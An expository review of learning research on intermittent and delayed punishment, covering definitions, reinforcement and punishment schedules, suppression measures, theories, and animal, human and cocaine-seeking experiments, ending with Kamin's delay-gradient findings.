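# Intermittent and Delayed Punishment: What Learning Research Shows

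## What punishment means in learning experiments and how it is measured

In the psychology of learning, punishment is a procedure in which a response produces an unpleasant event, or the loss of something good, and the response then becomes less frequent. The event is called the punisher, and it can be a shock, a loud noise, a loss of points, or a few minutes shut out of an enjoyable activity (time-out). Punishment is continuous when every instance of the response brings the punisher and intermittent when only some instances do. It is delayed when time passes between the response and the punisher. Much everyday punishment is both intermittent and delayed, as when a speeding driver passes a camera on only a few trips and the fine arrives weeks later.

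Psychologists have studied such cases since the 1930s, mostly with rats and pigeons and later with children and adults. They usually conclude that occasional or late punishment suppresses behavior weakly and briefly. How far this is true depends on how punishment and suppression are defined, and researchers have not always used the same definitions.

### Procedure and effect

Colombo dos Santos and Carvalho Neto sort the definitions of punishment in use into two types. Under a procedural definition, such as the one the behaviorist B. F. Skinner used in 1953, an experimenter punishes a response by making something unpleasant follow it or by taking something good away, whether or not the response declines. Under a functional definition, such as the one Nathan Azrin and William Holz used in 1966, the procedure counts as punishment only if the response declines.

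Shocking an animal for a response can be punishment in the procedural sense but not in the functional sense, because the response may not decrease. Church (1963), in the review *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*, describes dogs that had learned to jump a barrier to avoid a shock. When the experimenters reversed the arrangement and shocked the dogs only when they jumped, many kept jumping for a hundred trials, faster and more vigorously than before.

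A functional definition has a drawback, though. It makes "punishment reduces behavior" true by definition, leaving open only which events do so, how much and for how long. Azrin and Holz's version, as given in *Extinction and Punishment*, course notes from the University of Idaho, also requires the reduction to result from the "immediate delivery" of a stimulus. Taken literally, this excludes delayed punishment by definition. Church requires only that the event depend on the response, so researchers can vary and measure the delay.

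Many theorists tried to avoid the circularity by identifying unpleasant events in some other way. In his 1963 address *Punishment*, Solomon defines a punisher as a stimulus that an animal will learn to escape or avoid. The idea is sensible, but few experimenters checked that their stimuli met this definition. Church points out that Azrin's shocks to pigeons often lasted less than a tenth of a second, and doubts that a pigeon could learn to escape anything so short.

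Escape and avoidance are separate procedures, which Solomon illustrates with a six-foot alley whose floor can be electrified. In escape training, the shock is on when the gate opens and stops when the rat reaches the far end. In avoidance training, the rat has five seconds to get there before any shock begins. The rat learns to run in both. For punishment, Solomon starts with a hungry rat that already runs for food, then electrifies the alley and the goal box, and the rat soon stays in the start box.

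Solomon's punished rat also no longer finds food at the end, which complicates the example because a rat will eventually stop running for food that no longer comes, whether or not it is shocked. This decline is called extinction. It is harder to distinguish from punishment when the punisher is itself a loss, but *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) separates the two by whether the loss depends on the response. In punishment by loss, the good thing disappears only if the animal responds, whereas in extinction it stays away whatever the animal does.

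### The standard experiment

Most experimenters train a hungry animal to respond for food at a steady rate, then add the punisher while keeping the food schedule unchanged, so that extinction doesn't also reduce responding. Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, used a typical modern version of this design. Their mice had two levers, available in turn for five minutes at a time, and learned to press each at least 12 times a minute for pellets. Then every eighth press on one lever also produced a half-second foot shock. Pigeon experiments follow the same plan, but the birds peck a lit disc (the "key") instead of pressing a lever.

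Schedules are the rules that decide which responses have consequences. The same four serve for food and for punishers:

- Fixed ratio (FR): the consequence follows a set number of responses. On FR 8, every eighth press brings a shock. FR 1 is continuous punishment.
- Variable ratio (VR): the number varies around an average. On VR 8, a shock might follow the third press, then come after thirteen more, then after eight more.
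- Fixed interval (FI): the consequence follows the first response after a set time. On FI 60 s, a press at 20 seconds has no effect, and the first press after the minute is up brings the shock.
- Variable interval (VI): the same, with a time that varies around an average. On VI 30 s for food, a pellet might become available after 10 seconds, then after 50, then after 30, and the animal still has to press to get it.

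Experimenters like VI schedules for the food because animals respond on them at an even pace and lose little food by slowing down. For example, if a mouse on VI 30 s presses 12 times a minute at irregular moments, about 5 seconds pass between a pellet becoming available and the next press, so the mouse earns a pellet roughly every 35 seconds. If shock cuts its pressing to 4 a minute, the wait grows to 15 seconds and pellets come every 45 seconds. Pressing has fallen by two thirds, but food has fallen by only about a fifth. Shocks on FR 8 would drop from one every 40 seconds to one every two minutes. If the shocks were on an interval schedule instead, pressing less would barely reduce them.

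The basic measure is response rate, and suppression is the fall in that rate against a baseline:

suppression = 1 − (rate under punishment ÷ rate before punishment)

A mouse that goes from 12 presses a minute to 3 shows 75% suppression. Many laboratories instead report the ratio a/(a + b). Gregory and colleagues define a as the number of presses on the punished lever and b as the number on the unpunished one, so 0.5 means no preference and 0 means that the animal has stopped pressing the punished lever. Three presses on the punished lever and 12 on the unpunished one give a ratio of 0.2. Unlike the percentage, the ratio falls as suppression gets stronger.

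The ratio also changes when responding on the unpunished lever changes. The rats in *Instrumental aversion coding in the basolateral amygdala and its reversion by a benzodiazepine* pressed their unpunished lever more often as sessions went on. If unpunished presses (b) rise from 12 to 18 while punished presses (a) stay at 3, the ratio drops from 0.2 to 0.14, even though the punished response has not changed.

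### Four grades of effect

How much suppression an experimenter finds depends heavily on the strength of the punisher. Church distinguishes four grades that often appear as intensity rises:

1. Detection: the animal notices the event, and can use it as a cue, but responds as before.
2. Temporary suppression: responding falls and then recovers completely.
3. Partial suppression: responding falls and never fully recovers.
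4. Total suppression: responding stops and does not return.

Church's main illustration is an experiment by Eileen Karsh from 1962. Karsh trained rats to run down an eight-foot alley for food, then gave them one trial a day for 40 days with both food and a brief shock at the end. Rats that received 75 volts ran much like rats that received none. At 150 volts they slowed down but kept running. At 300 and 600 volts they stopped within a few trials. Azrin's pigeons gave a similar picture with a very different apparatus: no visible change at 10 volts, a reduced rate at 80, and complete suppression at 130 with slightly longer shocks. (The voltages are not comparable across the two laboratories, since the current that reaches the animal depends on the circuit.)

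On a functional definition, the 10-volt shock was not a punisher, as Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues say of weak events generally. The degree of suppression also depends on more than the shock. Solomon notes that many of the experiments that found only temporary suppression gave a hungry animal no other way to get food. When rats had a safe second route to the food, a very weak punisher could keep them off the old route for a long time. Evaluating a claim that punishment "only works briefly" therefore requires knowing how strong the punisher was and what else the animal could do, before considering schedules or delays.

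### Does the shock have to depend on the response?

A shock can slow an animal down even when it doesn't depend on what the animal does. William Estes reported in 1944 that shocks delivered without regard to lever pressing suppressed pressing about as much as shocks for pressing. If this were always true, contingency (the degree to which the punisher depends on the response) would hardly matter, and neither would much of the research on delay.

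Howard Hunt and Joseph Brady tested this in 1955, in an experiment that Church describes in detail. Their rats pressed a lever for food on a variable-interval one-minute schedule during 12-minute sessions, some of which included a three-minute signal. In one group, every press during the signal produced a 1.5-milliampere shock. The other group received two brief shocks of the same strength at the end of the signal, whether or not they had pressed.

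Rats punished with shock for pressing a lever and rats given unavoidable shocks both almost stopped pressing during the signal, so counting only those presses would not have distinguished the two procedures. But the rats given unavoidable shocks also pressed less on days with no signal or shock, and their suppression lasted considerably longer after the shocks ended. They crouched, froze and defecated, while the punished rats mostly started toward the lever but stopped before pressing it. In 1956, Azrin found a difference in the response rate itself. His pigeons pecked far less when their next peck triggered a shock than when the shock came regardless of whether they pecked.

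In both experiments, the groups did not receive the same number of shocks at the same times. The obvious fix is a yoked control, in which the experimenter pairs the animals at random. One animal in each pair produces shocks by responding, and its partner receives every one of those shocks at the same moment, whatever the partner is doing. Church argues that this fix can produce a false result, and a small invented example shows why.

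Suppose that half of all rats stop pressing after two shocks and half after six, whether or not the shocks follow their own presses. In a yoked experiment, one rat's presses produce the shocks, and its partner receives the same shocks regardless of what it does. If the rat in control stops after two shocks and its partner needs six, the shocks end for both and the partner keeps pressing indefinitely. In the reverse pairing, the partner stops after two shocks and the rat in control stops after six. When the two rats are alike, both stop. Across the four equally likely pairings, every rat in control stops pressing, but one in four yoked partners does not. The experimenter wrongly concludes that contingency matters.

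The variation between animals also matters. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues cite work by Marchant and colleagues in which a large population of rats, all given the same shock, split into a sensitive and an insensitive cluster.

Gregory and colleagues avoided the problem by yoking each mouse to itself. Eight mice spent five minutes with a lever on which every eighth press brought a shock. They then spent five minutes with a second lever while the apparatus replayed the same shocks at the same times, whether or not they pressed. The mice cut back on the lever that caused the shocks, the gap between the levers widened over three days, and the mice showed no loss of preference for the second lever. Differences in toughness between animals cannot explain this result. The lever that caused the shocks always came first, because the shocks had to occur before they could be replayed, but order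 seems unlikely to explain a gap that kept growing. The shock was weak, at 0.3 milliamperes. Church had expected the effect of contingency to show most clearly with weak shocks, since strong ones can stop all responding whether or not responding causes them.

### Why punishment suppresses

In 1913 Edward Thorndike, one of the founders of experimental work on animal learning, explained punishment as the opposite of reward. He held that a satisfying outcome strengthened the connection between a situation and a response, and that an annoying one weakened it. By 1932 he had abandoned the claim about punishment, writing that rewarding a connection strengthened it substantially, while punishing it "weakened it little or not at all."

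Estes (1967), in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*, attributes Thorndike's change of mind largely to the punishers he used. They caused little or no pain, and usually the "punishment" only indicated that an answer was wrong. These punishers were near the bottom of Church's scale, as was the slap from the lever in Skinner's 1938 experiment. When Estes used shocks, they suppressed responding promptly and uniformly. But strong suppression does not by itself confirm Thorndike's 1913 view that punishment weakens a learned connection, because a shock can stop an animal from pressing the lever in several ways that leave the connection intact.

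One explanation for why punishment suppresses behavior is conditioned fear. Because the sight of the lever has come before shock, it frightens the animal, which then stops working for food. Estes took this view in 1944, and Skinner gives much the same explanation in a passage in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*. The results from the self-yoked mice are hard to explain with the simplest version of this view, since both levers accompanied the same shocks. A defender can reply that the animal comes to fear the feel of pressing as well as the lever, in which case the contingency between pressing and shock would matter after all. Estes later saw a deeper problem, which was that nobody had explained *how* fear suppresses other behavior. Saying that the animal "freezes" only describes the suppression.

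Another possibility is that the shock makes the animal do something physically incompatible with the response. Edwin Guthrie's 1935 example was a dog learning to jump through a hoop, where it matters a good deal whether the dog is punished on its front or its rear. Church found some of the best support in a 1959 study by Harry Fowler, who gave rats a brief, mild shock as they touched food at the end of an alley. Some ran faster afterwards and some slower, depending on whether their reaction to the shock was compatible with running. This explanation works well for brief shocks but is harder to test in other cases, because the experimenter must decide which movements are incompatible with the response.

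O. H. Mowrer and James Dinsmoor explained punishment using both fear and reward. On their account, an animal that starts to press a lever feels its own movements, and these sensations arouse fear because they have come before shock (Dinsmoor preferred to speak of unpleasant stimulation). Stopping brings relief, which rewards whatever the animal does instead, and that other behavior replaces pressing. They therefore saw punishment as a form of avoidance learning, in which the animal learns to do anything other than the punished act.

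Dunham (1971), in *Punishment*, objected that nobody had measured the behavior that supposedly replaced the punished response. Researchers had only seen pressing fall and inferred a replacement. Dunham's laboratory observed nine gerbils that spent most of a half-hour session shredding paper, eating and drinking. The researchers punished three animals for each activity. The punished activity fell quickly in every case. Only one alternative rose above its earlier level, usually shredding paper or biting the grid floor. It rose slowly, after an initial disruption, so it could hardly have caused the rapid fall in the punished activity.

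The sample was only nine gerbils, and a supporter of Mowrer could say that the relief came from some brief act of stopping that no observer recorded. Dunham replied that a theory cannot be proved wrong if its critical events all happen unseen inside the animal. He proposed instead that animals inhibit responses that predict shock and separately increase the response that best predicts its absence. Estes had reached a related position in 1967. He noted that animals often learn active avoidance slowly, while punishment can suppress a response almost at once. He concluded that punishment inhibits the motivation behind the response, which is hunger when an animal presses for food. This would also explain why a signal for shock suppresses pressing for food but can speed up pressing that avoids shock.

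In 1963, Church called the choice between direct suppression and rewarded alternatives "a matter of taste" because no experiment had separated them. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues think most experiments involve more than one process, and that the contribution of each changes over time. Fear of the surroundings contributes most in the early sessions. It fades as the animal presses less and receives fewer shocks, and knowledge that a particular response brings a particular shock becomes more important. Both processes lower the press rate, so the press rate alone can't be used to tell them apart. The researchers recommend giving the animal a second, unpunished response. If both responses decline, the animal is probably afraid of the place, whereas if only the punished one declines, it has learned that this response brings the shock.

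## Punishing only some responses

### Shock for every nth peck

Researchers who say that occasional punishment is weaker than continuous punishment often cite an experiment with pigeons. In *Fixed-Ratio Punishment*, Azrin, Holz and Hake (1963) trained hungry birds to peck a key for food on a variable-interval schedule, then added a shock after every *n*th peck. They varied *n*, the strength of the shock and how hungry the birds were.

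When every *n*th peck was shocked, the birds at first pecked slowly after each shock, then faster and faster until the next one. With more experience the acceleration faded, and they settled at an even rate that was lower than before the shocks began. The size of *n*, the strength of the shock and the birds' hunger greatly affected the overall rate, but pecking between shocks stayed even. Shocking every *n*th peck suppressed pecking more slowly and less completely than shocking every peck.

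The even rate is a little surprising, because the first 99 pecks after a shock are safe on FR 100, and a bird that kept count could peck quickly at first and slow down near the hundredth. But counting would not help it avoid many shocks. Every peck brings the next shock one peck closer, so skipping the first peck after a shock helps as much as skipping the ninety-ninth.

Pigeons can learn when to expect a shock if it always comes at the same point in the food schedule. Richards (1969), in *Timeout and Punishment of a Single Response Within a Short Fixed Ratio*, gave four pigeons food for every fiftieth peck and a shock for the twenty-fifth peck of each fifty. Three of them came to peck in uneven bursts before the shock and quickly and steadily after it. The birds could also peck a second key to turn everything off for 30 seconds. Two birds used this key often, at first after the shock but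 later mostly before it, which suggests that they had learned to anticipate it.

Richards also describes a 1964 experiment in which Dardano and Sauerbrunn varied which peck was shocked within the same 50-peck schedule. Shocking the first peck made the birds wait a long time before starting. Shocking the twenty-fifth disturbed only the first half of the run, and shocking the fiftieth, which also brought the food, had no such local effect.

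### Counting shocks instead of responses

Intermittent punishment is weaker partly because it delivers fewer shocks for the same number of presses. A rat that gives up after three shocks will press three times if every press brings a shock, and 48 times if every sixteenth press does, though each shock may be equally effective in both cases. Beecroft, Kruger and Fisher, in *Reward-punishment relationships* (1969), therefore counted shocks as well as presses. They gave 64 rats one test session each, which ended when the rat had not pressed for 1,000 seconds. The shock lasted one second at 0.4 milliamperes. The table gives averages for the rats that earned a pellet with every press and for those that earned none.

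| Shock after | Presses, with food | Shocks, with food | Presses, without food | Shocks, without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every press | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Every 4th press | 14 | 4 | 22 | 5 |
| Every 16th press | 102 | 6 | 48 | 3 |
| No press | 234 | none | 234 | none |

With food available, the rats took about four shocks before they stopped pressing, whether the shock followed every press or every fourth press, so each shock was as effective on the intermittent schedule as on the continuous one. Each shock was less effective when it followed only one press in sixteen. Across the three food schedules that Beecroft and colleagues used, six of the 12 rats on this punishment schedule took more than seven shocks. Seven was the most that any rat took when shocks were more frequent and food was available.

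When pressing earned no food, the rats quit after a few shocks, even if only one press in sixteen was shocked. Beecroft and colleagues concluded that intermittent punishment may be weaker than continuous punishment only while the response still earns a reward. Each group had only four rats, and individual rats on the one-in-sixteen schedule made anywhere from 32 to 373 presses when food was available, so the averages are rough. The exception would also apply to few cases in practice, because most behavior that people want to punish still brings a reward.

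A small experiment seems at first to contradict this conclusion. *Operant suppression of electrodermal response rate as a function of punishment schedule* (1970) reports on 20 students and university employees whose skin responses (brief electrical changes in the skin) triggered an unpleasant tone. Some people heard the tone after every response, and others after every second one. In a 20-minute test after the tones had ended, responses had fallen to about half their original rate in people punished for every response, and had fallen less in those punished for every second one.

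Nobody was rewarding these skin responses, so on Beecroft and colleagues' account the schedule should have made little difference. But the treatment lasted a fixed 20 minutes, and people punished for every second response probably heard fewer tones in that time, which could explain the result. In a comparison with yoked partners, causing the tones mattered more under continuous than intermittent punishment. However, Church's objection to yoked controls applies here, and each of the four groups had only about five people.

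### Can a harsher punisher make up for a rarer one?

If suppression depended only on the average severity of punishment per response, a shock for one peck in a hundred would have to be a hundred times as bad as a shock for every peck to suppress pecking equally. It is hard to say whether the relationship is that exact, because nobody knows how many times worse a pigeon finds 10 milliamperes than 1. But strong shocks can suppress behavior even when they are very rare.

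*Paradoxical Effects of Shock* (Long, 2009) reviews the relevant experiments, including one by Lande (1981). Lande's 12 pigeons pecked for food on a VI 60 s schedule, and one peck in ten, on average, also produced a shock. Lande raised the intensity in steps. Seven of the birds pecked faster than before at some lower intensity, but shocks of 10 milliamperes or more slowed every bird. Lande then stopped raising the intensity and made the shocks rarer, at an average of one peck in 100, then one in 400, then one in 800, and they still reduced pecking. But the birds had by then experienced strong shocks for one peck in ten, so some of the suppression at one in 800 may have been left over from earlier sessions.

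Richards shocked pigeons for only one peck in fifty, but a 12-milliampere shock still severely suppressed pecking in two of them. One completed no runs of 50 pecks after its first session with the shock, and after 22 sessions Richards had to train it to peck again.

For the other two birds, Richards started the shock at 2 milliamperes and raised it by 2 after every three runs. One bird was still pecking at 12 milliamperes, although more slowly than before, and the other at 17. Four birds are too few to prove much, but Richards notes that Azrin, Holz and Hake had also kept pigeons responding at extremely high intensities by raising the shock gradually. Severe punishment can be effective even when it is infrequent, but it loses much of this advantage if the animal has been able to get used to it.

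Making punishment more frequent does not compensate as well for making it weaker. In a 1968 experiment by Appel, which Long also reviews, rats pressed a lever for milk on VI 60 s. One group received a shock for every press, and four other groups received shocks on fixed-interval schedules of 10, 30, 60 or 120 seconds. At 0.05 milliamperes, a very weak shock, the rats shocked for every press pressed more than before. From 0.2 milliamperes up, all five groups pressed less, including the rats that could receive at most one shock every two minutes.

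### Interval schedules and feedback

Azrin's 1956 experiment, in which pigeons pecked far less when their own pecks triggered the shocks, used interval schedules of punishment. As Church describes it, the birds pecked for food on a variable-interval three-minute schedule, while the key alternated between blue and orange every two minutes. Pecking had no bad consequences while the key was blue, but when it was orange, the first peck after a fixed or varying time triggered a half-second shock.

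Interval punishment can therefore be very effective, whether the interval is fixed or variable. But these pigeons had an unusually good reason to stop pecking, because they could avoid the shock completely, and lose little food, by waiting until the key turned blue.

Kaufman (1966), in *Intermittent punishment of responding maintained by variable ratio reinforcement*, got a very different result with five college students, who responded for rewards on a variable-ratio schedule. Some parts of the experiment had no shocks, some had a shock for every response, and some had shocks on a variable-interval schedule. The shocks were strong enough to stop all responding when they followed every response. On the interval schedule, the same shocks had no effect on three of the five students, even though the mean interval ranged from 15 to 0.8 seconds. Only one student slowed down partially, while the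 others either carried on as before or stopped completely.

Kaufman's explanation was feedback, meaning how much a change in responding changes the number of shocks. On a ratio schedule, shocks fall in proportion to responses. On a variable-interval schedule they barely fall, for the same reason that a mouse on VI 30 s loses little food by pressing less: the average time between shocks is the mean interval *t* plus the wait for the next response. If responses come at irregular moments at a rate *B*, that wait is about 1/*B*, so

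shock rate ≈ 1 / (*t* + 1/*B*)

Suppose *t* is 10 seconds. At 60 responses a minute, the wait is one second, so a shock comes every 11 seconds, or about 5.5 times a minute. At 30 responses a minute, the wait is two seconds, so a shock comes every 12 seconds, or 5 times a minute. Halving the response rate therefore avoids only one shock in twelve. The next table compares this schedule with a ratio schedule that produces the same number of shocks at 60 responses a minute.

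| Responses per minute | Shocks per minute on FR 11 | Shocks per minute on VI 10 s | Share of responses punished on VI 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 9% |
| 30 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 17% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 86% |

On the ratio schedule, one response in eleven brings a shock, however fast the person responds. On the interval schedule, the share of responses that bring a shock rises as responding slows, until almost every response is punished. Slowing down a little therefore prevents few shocks, and a person has to stop responding, or nearly stop, to avoid most of them.

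Kaufman's students also stood to lose rewards by slowing down, because they earned them on a ratio schedule. A student who responded half as often would earn half as much but receive nearly as many shocks. Kaufman therefore expected suppression to be all or none.

The argument is weaker when the mean interval is 0.8 seconds. If a student responds four times a second, the formula gives about 57 shocks a minute. Responding half as fast would reduce that to about 46, so the student would give up half the rewards to avoid a fifth of the shocks. That is still a bad trade, though no longer a useless one. It is still striking that anyone tolerated shocks at nearly this rate. They probably did so because continuous punishment at the same response speed would have meant 240 shocks a minute, so a student could reasonably accept the interval schedule and refuse the continuous one.

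### Gradual slowing or all-or-none?

If Kaufman was right, the *reward* schedule should determine whether people slow down gradually or all at once. Scobie and Kaufman (1969), in *Intermittent Punishment of Human Responding Maintained by Intermittent Reinforcement*, tested variable-interval (VI) and variable-ratio (VR) reward schedules in the same people. Subjects pressed a key for money in cycles of four parts, two on VI 30 s and two on VR 210. In one of the two parts on each schedule, pressing also brought shocks on VI 10 s.

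The experimenters explained the money schedules to some subjects. When the money came on the interval schedule, these subjects slowed down gradually as the shocks got stronger. When it came on the ratio schedule, stronger shocks led them to press either very fast or very slowly.

A short calculation shows why. Let a payment be worth *r*, let a shock cost *s* in the same units, and measure *B* in presses per second. With money on VR 210, the net gain per second is

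*rB*/210 − *s*/(10 + 1/*B*)

Earnings rise in proportion to the speed of pressing. The shock rate rises quickly at first and then levels off, because at most about one shock can occur every ten seconds. Slow pressing therefore brings a large share of the shocks but little of the money, so if pressing is worthwhile at all, the best strategy is to press as fast as possible.

With money on VI 30 s, the net gain is

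*r*/(30 + 1/*B*) − *s*/(10 + 1/*B*)

Both terms now level off, but the money levels off at a slower speed of pressing. Someone who goes from a press every second to a press every ten seconds loses less than a quarter of the money and avoids almost half of the shocks. The best average pause between presses, 1/*B*, is the one that satisfies

(30 + 1/*B*) / (10 + 1/*B*) = √(*r*/*s*)

If a shock is less than a ninth as bad as a payment is good, no pause satisfies the equation and it is best to press as fast as possible. The best pause is 10 seconds if the shock is a quarter as bad as the payment is good, and 30 seconds if it is four ninths as bad. The pause grows without limit as the shock gets closer to being as bad as the payment is good. So the ideal response to stronger shocks is to slow down gradually, as the instructed subjects did.

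The calculation ignores the effort of pressing and, more importantly, assumes that people know how the schedules work. When Scobie and Kaufman gave other subjects only minimal instructions, these subjects also pressed less at higher intensities, but their pressing did not differ clearly between the two money schedules. Some of the initial suppression also wore off within sessions. People seem to have taken account of how each schedule linked pressing to its consequences mainly when someone had told them about it.

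Suppression in animals doesn't require good feedback either. In Long's account of Appel's experiment, rats pressed less on every fixed-interval shock schedule at 0.2 milliamperes or above, although slowing down a little would have avoided few shocks. A rat that fears the lever, or the feel of pressing it, may slow down whether or not this prevents shocks.

### When occasional shocks speed up responding

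Interval punishment has another peculiarity, which the average shock rate conceals. The longer an animal waits before responding, the more likely it is that a shock has become available in the meantime. If shocks become available at random with a mean interval *t*, the chance that a response after a pause of *x* seconds brings one is

P(shock) = 1 − e^(−*x*/*t*)

With *t* = 30 seconds, a peck has a 3% chance of bringing a shock if it comes one second after the previous peck, and a 63% chance if it comes 30 seconds after. Fast pecking still brings more shocks per minute, but the shocks tend to follow pecks made after a long pause. An animal that learns from this to avoid long pauses will peck faster.

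Long's review suggests that this happens. Seven of the 26 articles reported that shocks raised response rates. Most of the increases came with weak shocks, and with schedules that used variable intervals or were designed to target long pauses. The experiments in which response rates only fell mostly used fixed-ratio shocks.

The clearest case is a 1981 experiment by Galbicka and Branch, in which squirrel monkeys pressed a lever for food on a variable-interval 60 s schedule. The monkeys pressed faster when about a third of the presses that followed an unusually long pause brought a shock to the tail. They pressed more slowly when a shock of the same strength followed one press in thirty at random, regardless of the pause.

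In *Molecular contingencies in schedules of intermittent punishment* (1992), Arbuckle and Lattal tried to isolate the role of pauses in two experiments with pigeons. The first compared variable-interval shocks with a schedule designed to make shocks depend less on pause length. Both schedules reduced long pauses equally, though Arbuckle and Lattal had expected the variable-interval shocks to reduce them more. According to Long, both schedules also made the birds peck faster than they did without shock. Arbuckle and Lattal suspected that the variable-interval shocks, which came first, had changed the birds' pecking for the rest of the experiment.

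In the second experiment, Arbuckle and Lattal shocked pecks that followed short pauses in some conditions and pecks that followed long pauses in others. The targeted pauses became less common. The effect on the overall rate varied from bird to bird, so an experimenter who looked only at pecks per minute would have missed an orderly result. Arbuckle and Lattal took this as a warning about measurement, because a shock that seems to have no effect on responding, or even to increase it, may be suppressing the combination of pause and peck it followed.

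The strength of the shock matters here too. In 1985, Sizemore and Maxwell gave rats a shock for every press that came more than eight seconds after the previous one. The rats pressed faster when the shock was 0.1 or 0.2 milliamperes, but stopped pressing altogether at 0.3 and 0.4, even though pressing quickly would have avoided the shocks. Long's four experiments, with 16 rats in all, had similar results. Response rates rose when weak shocks followed long pauses, and fell when the shocks were strong or followed short pauses.

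Long suggests that a stronger shock suppresses a whole sequence of pauses before it, including short ones, rather than only the last pause. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that a strong enough shock frightens a rat away from the lever entirely.

Pauses do not explain every increase in response rate. Lande's pigeons received shocks on a variable-ratio schedule, where a peck is equally likely to bring a shock however long the pause before it, and seven of them still pecked faster at low shock intensities. Punishing slow responses also does not always speed them up. Church describes experiments by Logan in which rats ran down a four-foot alley with an electrified final foot. The rats slowed down when they were shocked for running fast, but they did not speed up when they were shocked for running slowly.

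### How the reward changes the result

Beecroft and colleagues cite two early experiments that seem to disagree about whether animals put up with more shocks when responding earns them more food. In 1967, Church and Raymond found that punishment suppressed rats' lever pressing less when food became available every 12 seconds on average than when it became available every five minutes. A year later, Holz found that stronger shocks reduced pigeons' pecking by the same proportion on a key that produced more food and a key that produced less.

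The two results may not conflict. Church and Raymond's food schedules differed by a factor of 25, and Holz's by only a factor of four. Holz's pigeons also had both keys available at once, so they could compare the two directly.

A 1966 experiment by Filby and Appel supports the same conclusion as Church and Raymond's. Their rats received both food and shocks on variable-interval schedules with the same mean interval, which was 30, 60 or 180 seconds depending on the group. At 0.2 milliamperes, only the 180-second group slowed down, and the other groups sped up. At 0.4, the 60-second group slowed down too. The 30-second group, which received the most frequent shocks and the most frequent food, did not slow down until 0.6. If only the frequency of shocks mattered, the groups should have slowed down in the reverse order. Because the frequencies of food and shocks changed together, the experiment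 cannot show how much of this was due to the food.

The reward schedule also affects when punishment suppresses responding. When every peck brings a shock, pigeons fed on a variable-interval schedule settle at a lower but stable rate of pecking. On a fixed-ratio schedule, Richards notes, they pause longer after each food delivery and then peck at their usual speed. A short recording that happened to miss those pauses would show no effect of punishment.

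### Cocaine, food and shocks on a random share of trials

Addiction researchers use intermittent punishment because drug use also has bad consequences only some of the time. They call a rat "punishment resistant" if it keeps seeking a drug despite shocks. In *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats*, Jones, Spencer and colleagues (2024) compared ratio and interval reward schedules in 120 rats trained with cocaine and 55 trained with food.

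Each trial had two steps. The rat first pressed a "seeking" lever until it met a requirement, and then a single press on a "taking" lever delivered the reward. For some rats, each seeking press had a one-in-twenty chance of meeting the requirement (a random-ratio schedule). For others, the first press after a random time averaging 60 seconds met the requirement (a random-interval schedule). After training, for four days, a random third of the trials included a 0.3-second shock at the end of the seeking step, though the rats could still collect the reward on those trials.

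Rats seeking cocaine completed fewer trials on both schedules once the shocks began, but the number fell more on the ratio schedule. Males on the interval schedule completed fewer trials than males on the ratio schedule before punishment, but more during it. When the reward was food, females were again more resistant to punishment on the interval schedule, while males were resistant on both.

Part of this difference could come from what the researchers counted. On an interval schedule, a rat can press much less and still finish nearly as many trials, for the same reason that Kaufman's students could not avoid many shocks by slowing down. Jones and colleagues found that pressing fell more than rewards on the interval schedule, while the two fell equally on the ratio schedule. But they concluded that this could not explain the extra resistance. In the cocaine groups, presses on the seeking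 lever also fell less on the interval schedule than on the ratio schedule.

Their preferred explanation is habit. Earlier research had found that interval schedules tend to make a response habitual, meaning the animal keeps making it even when the outcome has lost its value. The same laboratory had linked punishment resistance to the continued use of habits. The new experiment shows that the reward schedule affects resistance, but not that habit is the reason.

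Pelloux, Murray and Everitt (2014), in *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, used a similar but harsher two-step task. On a random half of the trials, the rat received a shock *instead of* its reward. The rats therefore also lost half of their rewards, so a fall in responding cannot be due to the shocks alone.

All the groups in the first experiment completed fewer trials over eight days of punishment, but rats working for sugar water cut back much more than rats working for cocaine. For rats working for cocaine, shocks for pressing the taking lever were less effective than shocks for pressing the seeking lever. This difference disappeared when the rats could also get sugar water by poking their noses into a food tray.

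In a second experiment, the rats had access to cocaine for either one or six hours a day before any punishment. The sugar water helped to suppress cocaine seeking in rats with a long history of the drug, much as a safe second route to food had strengthened the effect of weak punishers in the experiments that Solomon described. But Pelloux and colleagues classed a significant proportion of these rats as compulsive, because they kept seeking cocaine even though half of their attempts ended in a shock and an alternative was available.

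## Punishing after a delay

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the punisher came within about a second of the response. Parents, employers and courts can rarely act that fast. In a 1924 passage that Church quotes, the behaviorist John Watson called it "ridiculous" to think that a beating in the evening could stop a child from repeating something done that morning. Experiments with rats support a milder version of Watson's view. Even a few seconds of delay can weaken a punisher, but a stronger shock or a signal can restore much of its effect.

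### How much a delay costs

In a 1959 experiment that Church describes, Leon Kamin measured the effect of delaying punishment. He trained rats in a box with two halves, where a signal came on ten seconds before a 1.1-milliampere shock. A rat could avoid the shock by moving to the other half in time. Once a rat had done this 11 times in a row, Kamin reversed the rule, so that crossing during the signal brought a shock and staying put was safe. Depending on the group, the shock came 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 seconds after the crossing. A control group received no further shocks.

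The longer the delay, the more times the rats crossed before they stopped, a relationship psychologists call a delay gradient. Even the rats shocked after 40 seconds stopped considerably sooner than the controls, which Kamin attributed to general fear. That explanation doesn't quite fit, because these rats had learned to cross to avoid shock, so fear might have made them cross more. They may instead have weakly associated crossing with the shock 40 seconds later.

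Kamin's rats were not working for food, unlike most of the animals in the experiments on intermittent punishment, but Mowrer and Ullman had found a similar pattern with food in 1945. They trained rats to go to a cup and eat during a three-second buzzer, then began to shock them for eating before the buzzer stopped. The rats could avoid the shock by waiting three seconds to eat. The shock came 3, 6 or 12 seconds after the buzzer began, and the later it came, the less often the rats waited.

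Church lists other experiments that found a gradient in a Y-shaped maze, a lever box and a two-sided box like Kamin's. Camp, Raymond and Church also reported a gradient in 1967 in rats that pressed a lever for food. But Bevan and Dukes found no gradient in 1955.

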